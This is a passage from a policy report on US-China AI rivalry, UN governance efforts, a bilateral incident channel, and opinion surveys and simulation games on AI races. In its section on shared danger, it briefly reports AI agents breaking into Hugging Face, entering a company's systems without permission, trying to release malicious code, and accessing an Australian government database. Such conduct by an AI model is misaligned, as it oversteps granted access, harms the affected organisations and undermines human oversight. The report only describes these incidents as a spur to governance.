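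Chatham House thinks China could not accept inspections that gave outsiders access to its confidential models and training methods. This matters because a state gives up little by supporting rules if nobody can check whether it follows them.

### Multilateralism or a bid for leadership?

China's support for institutions could reflect both a desire to lead and a willingness to accept limits on its own power, as US support did in Ikenberry's account of the postwar order. The best test is whether China will accept a rule that requires it to give something up. It has given up very little so far by supporting the UN panel and the Global Dialogue.

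The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is harder to judge. China proposed it in July 2025 and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters, so other governments may suspect that it will serve Chinese interests. But the UN is multilateral even though its headquarters are in the United States. By Ruggie's definition, whether the new organisation is multilateral depends mainly on whether its rules will bind China in the same way as they bind its smallest member.

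China's position as the second power in AI may explain much of its behaviour. A state that is behind has more to gain from rules that restrain the leader, and less to lose in a forum where every country has one vote, especially if many voters want cheaper access to technology. If so, China's enthusiasm for common institutions should fade as its AI catches up. China has become less enthusiastic about the military AI summits, which is consistent with this explanation, but it has shown no sign yet of a similar change on civilian AI.

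### What other governments say about the two powers

In the UN General Assembly's debate of September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it. Many leaders wanted common rules. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called for regulation of AI and the big technology companies. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, promised to make control of AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards.

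These leaders clearly disagree with Washington, but that alone does not prove the third step of the claim. According to reports of their speeches, they mostly criticized companies and machines. Miliband said that preventing disaster could not be left to technology leaders. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, feared that AI would soon start deciding what happens on the battlefield.

Governments may have practical reasons not to criticise the United States by name. Chatham House believes that middle powers have become less interested in strict rules because they worry about losing access to the best technology, and that fear of an American backlash is one reason the European Union has moved away from regulation. If so, a government could see unilateralism, resent it and keep quiet. But analysts have inferred these motives, and governments that didn't mind the American position would also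 keep quiet.

Official statements from India and African countries show their preferences more clearly than their perceptions. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS group, whose members include Brazil, India, China, South Africa, Egypt and Ethiopia, called for AI governance centred on the UN. Washington published its Action Plan a few weeks later, so they were not reacting to it. Chatham House thinks many developing countries care most about getting infrastructure, data and computing power. The United States and China can both supply these, so such countries have a reason to stay on good terms with each. That would be harder if the United States enforced its reported warning against belonging to both camps.

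*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that China used its role as host of the November summit of Asia-Pacific economies to promote free trade, in contrast to what it often calls rising protectionism and unilateralism. This is weak evidence about AI, because the subject was trade and China benefits if other countries accept its description.

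Russia's deputy ambassador told the Security Council that each state should decide on its own controls for AI, and that any dialogue should rest on consensus. This is close to the American position. Russia has no lead in AI to protect, so its position is a problem for the claim that states resist shared rules in order to protect a lead.

Commentators are more willing than governments to describe motives. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* read Kratsios's September 2025 speech to the Security Council as a declaration that the United States would lead the world in AI "in perpetuity". The title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) conveys a similar sense of separation. Both institutions are American, so their readings are weak evidence of what officials in New Delhi or Nairobi believe.

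### Does talk of a race create one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could do harm even if no race existed, because it would create suspicion and make dialogue harder. They thought a real race would be even worse. They wrote before today's language models, when much of this was speculation. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh applied the argument to China, which he doubted was racing for superintelligence.

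In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that a race makes speed the priority, so companies and governments share less information about risks. Each side may begin to see even the other's precautions as hostile, and politicians may then find it hard to cooperate without appearing to give up an advantage. AI adds the danger that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning system for an attack and have very little time to check.

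The argument is plausible and resembles Jervis's account of the security dilemma. But Xiao offers no data on whether talk of an AI race has changed any government's decision.

Turobov, Coyle and Harding reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Moving beyond competition*. They found that four international organisations' approaches to AI complemented one another, despite the common idea that one country's gain is another's loss. They examined 714 policy documents issued between 2016 and March 2024: 363 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), 145 from NATO, 143 from the World Trade Organization and 63 from the UN. They used ChatGPT to help identify themes, then reviewed the results by hand.

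The sample helps explain this result. International organisations exist to promote cooperation, so their documents are likely to sound cooperative. About 71% of these documents came from the OECD and NATO, and China belongs to neither. The study also ends before Trump's second term. It therefore shows that race talk did not dominate these organisations' documents by early 2024, but it doesn't show how the United States and China were behaving towards each other.

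Talk of a race has evidently not prevented small deals between the United States and China. The United States announced in 2025 that it was "winning the race", but it later loosened some limits on chip sales to China and agreed to talk about AI risks. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Trump agreed to the talks while describing victory over China as the main thing that mattered.

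Some of the competition would probably exist without the race talk. Bessent reported in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they could buy with a licence, because they were trying to build their own. A country that might lose access to foreign chips has good reason to develop its own, however politely the other side describes its policy. Race talk may matter more in domestic politics, where it can make any concession look like a defeat. Bessent seemed aware of this when he insisted that an agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

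### Pax Silica and the declaration on AI opportunity

The second Pax Silica summit, held in Washington in June 2026, went beyond supply chains. Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity and argued that governments should not approach AI mainly through restriction. Landau said more than 20 countries supported the initiative.

Chatham House calls Pax Silica a "coalition of capabilities", in which governments exchange economic benefits instead of relying on shared democratic principles. It sees this as part of a wider change in the US-European alliance. It also cites the AI scholar Anton Leicht, who thinks common interests might eventually hold such a coalition together better than common values.

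The supply agreements do not obviously replace any UN work, since the UN was not going to organise the trade in advanced chips. The declaration is more of a challenge to open institutions because it takes a position on regulation, and Landau promoted it while attacking the UN. Still, Britain has joined Pax Silica and continues to call for global standards. At least until Washington makes them choose, members can apparently want both American technology and universal rules.

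### The channel between Washington and Beijing

At a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Some observers compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. As the summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had produced no formal AI agreement. The White House published the details of the channel and dialogue late that night.

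| Date in 2026 | What officials announced | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September | China's commerce ministry: the two sides had held their first AI dialogue, within their trade talks | What they had discussed |
| 25–26 September | Both governments: an incident channel and a dialogue, with a meeting due by November | Which incidents count and what each side should report |
| 10 November | Bessent: the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing models before release | How much each would reveal |
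| 19 November | Xi: the two countries should coordinate on AI security risks and keep AI under human control | How they would do so |
| 20 November | Bessent: Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must be involved in major military decisions | What counts as "major" and how anyone would check |

The first entry comes from Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and Xi's remarks come from Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

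It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Bessent had expected Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November to advance it. Reports of that meeting, which lasted an hour and also covered trade and Iran, do not mention a separate session on AI. The leaders' conversation may have replaced the planned round, or officials may have postponed it.

The agreement on military decisions is the most interesting result of the Shenzhen meeting, though the main evidence for it is Bessent's description. In Xinhua's account, Xi spoke about human control of AI in general terms. A few weeks earlier, the United States had voted against the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons. Its willingness to tell China that humans should stay in control suggests that American officials object more to the UN's role than to the principle. But a promise about "major" military operations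 might not cover a single drone, so the two positions may be more consistent than they look.

The deal resembles an outcome that some models of technology races predict, where the leaders cooperate with each other and leave out most other states. It is bilateral and does not require either country to slow down.

### Shared danger as a reason to cooperate

Chatham House expects that a lasting system of AI governance may emerge only after a crisis, once doing nothing has clearly become worse than working together. The incidents of July 2026 were a mild test of this idea. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and versions of Anthropic's Claude entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code.

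Barrot names these incidents as his reason for calling the Security Council meeting. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), he writes that they happened even though both companies had promised to make their models safer. When the Council debated AI in September 2025, speakers described it in broad terms as a "double-edged sword", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*. The 2026 meeting was the Council's first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the danger of losing control of them. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

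The incidents clearly led France to act, but they did not change the American view of global governance. Kratsios rejected global governance in February, before the incidents, and again in September. The channel with China was new and came only two months after the incidents. However, Bessent said the dialogue was meant both to guard against shared risks and to prevent misunderstandings, and the second reason would have applied even without the incidents. Trump and Xi also agreed in September to speed up work on communication between their armed forces during a crisis, so the AI channel may have been part of a general improvement in relations.

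Nuclear accidents produced a faster response. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, states took only five months to adopt a convention requiring governments to notify others of accidents that could affect them. They already had the International Atomic Energy Agency, which could host the talks and pass on the warnings. No comparable agency exists for AI, and the United States is asking the G20 not to create one. Radiation had also spread across much of Europe, whereas the incidents of July 2026 did far less damage.

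### Would a private channel help or replace wider agreements?

Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Altman told the Council that rival countries had cooperated before when they faced a powerful new technology. During the Cold War, one bilateral arrangement came just before a wider one. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In August, they and Britain signed a treaty, open to other states, that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The hotline may not have helped produce the treaty, since fear of another crisis could explain both.

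The AI channel could help other countries if Washington and Beijing agreed on what counts as a serious incident and published the definition. Altman, Amodei and the scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, all asked the Council for better reporting of incidents. Costa Rica's proposal for compatible incident reports by 2027 would also be easier to carry out if the two governments already used the same terms.

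The channel could also reduce the pressure for a wider agreement. The United States and China would warn each other, and Washington could tell the G20 that the problem was under control. But an accident with an American or Chinese model can harm people elsewhere, as it did when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, a French-American company, and the Australian database. France and Australia are not part of the channel, and the announcements don't oblige either power to pass a warning on to them.

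## Surveys, experiments and simulation games

Surveys can show whether the individual officials who value AI most are also the ones who resist common rules, which a government's vote cannot show. Experiments can test whether people become less willing to cooperate after hearing about an AI race. However, most respondents are ordinary citizens, who do not negotiate treaties and may never have thought about one.

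### How much Americans want to lead

In spring 2025 researchers asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for their country to be the world leader in AI. According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% rated its importance at least 6 out of 10. The share was much lower in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), where 43% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 called American leadership extremely or very important.

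Opinion may have changed between the two surveys, but the different answer scales could explain the whole gap. RAND's scale ran from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest), so a 6 is barely above the middle. Pew offered worded answers, and someone who would have given RAND a 6 might well have chosen "somewhat important" in Pew's survey.

| Where the line is drawn | Share of Americans |
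|---|---|
| Pew, at least somewhat important | 77% |
| RAND, 6 or more | 72% |
| RAND, 8 or more | 56% |
| RAND, 9 or more | 44% |
| Pew, extremely or very important | 43% |
| RAND, 10 | 37% |

On either scale, roughly two Americans in five feel strongly about leading in AI, and most of the rest care a little. Pew found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call leadership extremely or very important (54% against 34%), and that people aged 65 and over were more than twice as likely to do so as those under 30. When asked which country was more advanced in developing AI, 36% of Americans chose China and 12% chose the United States, while a third were not sure.

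RAND's most useful result for the claim is that, after allowing for age, sex and education, people who said they knew AI applications well cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China taking the lead. RAND infers that they see AI mainly as an opportunity, and that worry about Chinese leadership comes from broader views of China. The result resembles the first step of the claim, in which people value AI as a national asset, but it lacks the fear of a rival that drives the race models. Neither question mentioned rules or treaties, so the answers don't show whether these people would also prefer the United States to act without such limits.

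### Leadership or rules?

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered American voters polled by Change Research in April 2026 preferred stricter AI rules, even if these might let China take the lead. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. In a survey of 2,299 voters a year earlier, a majority preferred stricter rules at the expense of American companies' competitiveness, but a majority also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China down.

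The wording again affects the results. An earlier poll by America's New Majority Project asked which was the greater risk to American safety, rapid AI development at home or the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI. A plurality chose Chinese leadership, and the project concluded that this threat can soften support for restrictions. Change Research had presented losing the lead as something voters might accept in exchange for safety, whereas this poll presented Chinese leadership as itself a threat to safety, which is closer to how American officials talk about it.

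Both polls concern domestic rules, which would not apply to Chinese companies. A treaty would bind both countries, so voters willing to risk their country's lead over China for domestic rules should find a treaty easier to accept, provided they trust China to comply.

According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 55% of 1,007 likely voters supported coordinating with allies on AI standards and 26% opposed it. Support for federal oversight was higher, ranging from 59% to 78% across the eight versions of that question. Coordinating with allies is also an easy test of support for multilateral cooperation, since it need not include China or most other countries.

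An agreement with China was no less popular in an earlier poll by the same institute, cited in China Brief's *Survey* (2024). In November 2023, 59% of American voters supported a US-Chinese ban on AI in drone warfare and 20% opposed it. A month earlier, 71% of American adults had disapproved of Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China. These results are compatible because a ban would restrain China, while a chip sale would help it. Many Americans may therefore accept limits on both countries and still want to keep China behind. The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026) describes a poll from June 2025, shortly after President Trump's large tariff increases, in which most Americans also favoured cooperation with China in general.

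### Do the AI powers want national rules?

The best international comparison comes from an experiment that Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran in December 2025 and reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. This random variation let the researchers work out how much each feature affected the choice.

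Safety mattered most. Proposals that aimed at safety were chosen about 12 percentage points more often than those that aimed at innovation. The preference for international over national rules was only about a quarter as large, and it differed by country:

- People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules.
- Americans had no clear preference.
- Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and did so strongly when the subject was AI in warfare.

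The claim predicts this pattern, in which the publics of the two leading AI powers were the least interested in common rules. Lundgren and Tallberg point out that preferences on trade and the environment also tend to reflect a country's competitive position. But the United States and China are also the two largest military and economic powers, so their citizens might be just as uninterested in international rules on pandemics or fishing. Germany, India and the United Kingdom rank among the top ten countries in AI, yet their citizens preferred international rules.

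Comparing people within countries gives the claim less support. Before the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked respondents whether they saw AI as more of an opportunity or a risk to society. Those who saw a risk cared much more about safety, but the two groups differed little in how much they wanted international rules. If valuing AI made people want their country to be free of international constraints, those who saw an opportunity should have favoured national rules more. This is only a partial test, because someone can think AI is good for humanity without seeing it as a source of national power.

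General attitudes to cooperation mattered more. People who wanted their country to work with others, even if that meant giving up some sovereignty, clearly preferred international rules, while those who rejected this had almost no preference. This fits the rival explanation for American votes at the UN, that a government's view of international bodies matters more than its view of AI.

### Support for military AI

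In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries to rate six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The autonomous system was the least popular use in all nine places, though its average rating fell below the scale's midpoint only in Britain.

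People who think AI is good for society were much more willing to accept its military use. After allowing for their other views, their support for military AI rose by 0.45 points for each extra point in their rating of AI's benefits, but by only 0.17 for each extra point in their willingness to use military force. In this sense the first step of the claim holds for individuals, since enthusiasm for AI carries over to its use as a military asset.

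Supporting military AI does not necessarily mean rejecting common rules. Jungherr and colleagues found that people with more confidence in international rules and cooperation were slightly more supportive of military AI. They had expected more support from people with little confidence in the international order, because those people would feel less protected. Respondents therefore do not seem to treat military AI and international cooperation as alternatives.

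People who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents may fear AI because it is powerful, expect rivals to build it and conclude that their own country needs it too. That reasoning would follow the logic of the security dilemma. They also suggest that some people may simply consider AI important and therefore rate both its risks and its uses highly. A survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

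The survey also measured how far people trusted the major powers to behave responsibly, which is closer to the third step of the claim. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI, but only slightly, by about 0.05 points for each point of distrust. Distrust of the United States had no such effect, so people in these countries who expect Washington to behave irresponsibly do not appear to want military AI as protection. The question was about a country's behaviour in general, so the answers can't show whether anyone sees American AI policy as unilateral.

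### Does hearing about a race change minds?

Xiao argues that the language of a race is changing how the public in both countries understands US-Chinese relations. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe had tested part of this idea with a survey of 2,000 American adults in June 2018. They published the results in 2019, in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All respondents first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the two countries. Some then read one of three short news articles:

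- **Stay ahead.** A senior National Security Council official said that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- **Risk of war.** Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- **Common humanity.** The article gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

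On average, people weakly supported both more military AI and cooperation. The correlation between their answers was only −0.05, so support for one barely predicted support for the other. This is some of the clearest evidence against a simple link between the first two steps, at least among the public and before ChatGPT.

Only the Musk article had a measurable effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. It did not measurably increase support for cooperation. The article about staying ahead did not measurably change either answer, which counts against the idea that nationalist messages easily turn people against cooperation.

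The result for the Musk article could be a fluke. Three articles and two policies give six possible effects. Even if none were real, six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have about a one in four chance of producing at least one apparent effect. It is also odd that Hawking's article had no apparent effect, since it contained the same warning about war.

A larger problem is that even the people who read no article had been told about an arms race, so the experiment compared different messages about a race and could not measure the effect of hearing about one for the first time. A better version would not mention a race to one group, and would then ask about a specific treaty with inspections. It could also tell some respondents that China had already agreed, to test whether reciprocity matters.

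*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, an online post, describes a much smaller experiment with 42 members of a discussion channel for readers of the forum LessWrong. About half first imagined that they were the US president and had just learned of a Chinese AI breakthrough. This group gave higher estimates of the chance that the two countries would cooperate. For example, its estimate for a robust pause in AI development by both countries was 19%, against 13% in the other group. With about 20 people in each group, such a difference could easily be due to chance. The participants were also predicting what governments would do, not saying what they themselves would accept.

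### Power shifts and trade

Better-designed experiments exist on trade. Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2024), in *Great power dynamics and international economic cooperation*, ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States on how a possible shift in power affects support for freer trade between the two countries. The results supported their expectation that citizens of the rising power would be more supportive, because their country would gain influence over the rules and could use them to its advantage.

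If the same holds for AI, the fear of losing a lead may harm cooperation more than holding a lead does. That would make Pew's finding important, since three times as many Americans think China is ahead as think their own country is. This pattern would also conflict with Fearon's bargaining logic, which implies that a state with a shrinking lead should settle early. The reason may be that citizens don't reason like negotiators, or that they doubt a rising rival would keep its word.

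But trade differs from AI in a way that could reverse the result. Freer trade helps a rising power keep growing, while a limit on AI might stop it from catching up. Americans who fear being overtaken could therefore oppose a trade deal but support an AI limit, and Chinese citizens could do the opposite. Lundgren and Tallberg's results are consistent with this, because it was Chinese respondents who preferred national AI rules. However, Lundgren and Tallberg measured preferences without telling people about a power shift, whereas Nguyen and colleagues studied the effect of one.

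The benefits also differ, because trade brings cheaper goods and new customers fairly soon, whereas an AI treaty would ask people to give something up now to avoid a danger that may never arrive. A trade partner can also see a tariff but not what runs in a data centre. Americans seem to treat technology as a special case. American Compass, a think tank, found that even people it classed as China hawks preferred closer economic cooperation to further separation, by 55% to 24%. Yet most Americans were sceptical of sharing technology with China.

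### People closer to power

The opinions of diplomats, ministers and military planners matter more to a treaty than the public's, and the two may differ. Officials know more about the subject, and their careers may depend on not appearing weak towards a rival. As a rough test of whether social position makes a difference, Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 people who had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 people who had none of these. The elite group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 percentage points weaker, but its preference for international rules was not significantly different.

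If officials resemble this group, they may worry less than the public about AI's dangers but be no more opposed to common rules. But few people in the group are likely to work on foreign policy or AI. A bank manager in São Paulo counts as elite here, and her opinion may be a poor guide to what a Brazilian arms control negotiator thinks.

In April 2024, researchers surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the two most prestigious in China, China Brief reported. Some of these students will probably become Chinese officials. About 80% expected AI to do more good than harm, but 61% disagreed that it would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

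The students' support for cooperation had limits. More of them opposed (43%) than favoured (35%) a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems. American polls from 2023 had found majority support for similar pauses. The students may have wanted to cooperate on safety without slowing development, which is also their government's stated aim. They may also have answered cautiously. The survey was anonymous, but participants had to give an account name on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, to be paid, and the question about cooperation with the United States was politically sensitive.

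### Playing out a race

Simulation games can show how informed people decide under pressure. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams usually represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. They are working towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policies and how to spend its research capacity, and it may keep either choice secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes using dice.

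Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Several patterns fit the claim:

- Companies usually sided with their own governments, which produced an American bloc and a Chinese one.
- Only a few games led to an agreement to slow down or develop the AI jointly, and at least one team usually broke it.
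- In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.
- No team delayed the final deployment of its AI over immediate safety concerns, although facilitators offered this choice in almost every game.

The last result is striking because many players knew a good deal about AI. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Some teams did agree to pause earlier in the game, which often led to better outcomes. Negotiations close to the end usually failed because there was too little time to settle the terms.

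Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that players in the losing bloc felt justified in attacking because nothing guaranteed their country's independence once the other side had won. The researchers came to see an agreement that protects each state's autonomy as critical, preferably one made years in advance. In the game, at least, fear of domination hindered cooperation more than any dislike of rules.

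In the games, agreements and trust often broke down when an election moved the presidency from a Democrat to a Republican. This is consistent with the argument that a change of government, not AI, explains the change in American votes after 2024. But the players were acting out their own idea of a Republican president, and the facilitators noticed that even Americans had trouble switching convincingly between the parties.

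The evidence has other weaknesses, most of which Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge. The three facilitators had helped design the game, and they both decided the results of players' actions and wrote up what they had seen. They had records in writing for only 17 of the 43 games. Almost half the games took place in Britain and only one took place in Asia, so the players who imagined how China would behave were mostly Western. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be unusually worried about AI.

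The game's rules encourage players to race. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum (one side's gain tends to be another's loss), and they deliberately made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality. After an agreement, facilitators sometimes asked each team in secret whether it wanted to cheat, which may have prompted players to consider it. Players on the last turn also have no future cooperation to protect. Their refusal to delay deployment is therefore weak evidence of what a president would do.

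Other countries hardly appear in the game. The designers tried adding teams without their own advanced AI, but found that these teams could do little and rarely affected the outcome. Governments without advanced AI hold most of the votes in the UN General Assembly, and their reactions make up the last two steps of the claim.
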